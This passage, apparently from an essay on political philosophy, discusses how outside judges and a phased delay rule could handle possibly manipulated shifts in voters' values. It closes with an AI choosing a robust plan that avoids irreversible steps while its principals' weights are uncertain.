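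Some rules therefore have to be broad, and somebody has to apply them. A judge from outside has no seat to gain. In the book that contains *Laundering preferences*, Goodin similarly argues that public officials can sometimes judge a person's interests better than she can because they have no personal stake, for instance when she has adapted her preferences to save face. Goodin relies on elections to keep those officials honest. The parliament can't do quite the same, since the voters' values are in dispute. Outside judges may also have opinions about rivers, and may consult the same AI systems as everyone else. It would help if each side could veto some candidates, and if the judges had to publish their reasons and their error rates on test cases with known answers.

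A delay can be applied without anyone judging why values changed. Suppose every changed seat moves a quarter of the way each year. Growth would hold 55 seats after one year, 50 after two, 45 after three and 40 after four. Conservation would have no majority until some time in the third year, which leaves two years for a leak or an audit to reveal manipulation, or for people to reconsider. Because the rule treats everyone alike, it insults nobody and gives nobody a reason to accuse a neighbour. It also reduces what a manipulator gains, especially one who needs a quick result.

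Delay imposes a four-year wait on Group 1's eight members, who did nothing to deserve it, and it favours the old value just as false alarms do. It also doesn't help when an influence lasts and nobody discovers it. Delay works best alongside the other two, as a short waiting period for all changes. A judge can extend the period when someone shows a specific reason for doubt, under rules that limit how long an extension lasts.

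The AI has to act while the twelve seats are still in dispute and growth's weight could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.52. Across that range, the mixed plan scores 5.5 and is never more than 0.5 below the best available plan. The reserve could be as much as 0.7 below the best, and the industrial park as much as 2 below. The mixed plan is therefore the safest choice until the principals know whose seats they are, provided it doesn't build on anything they can't later restore.
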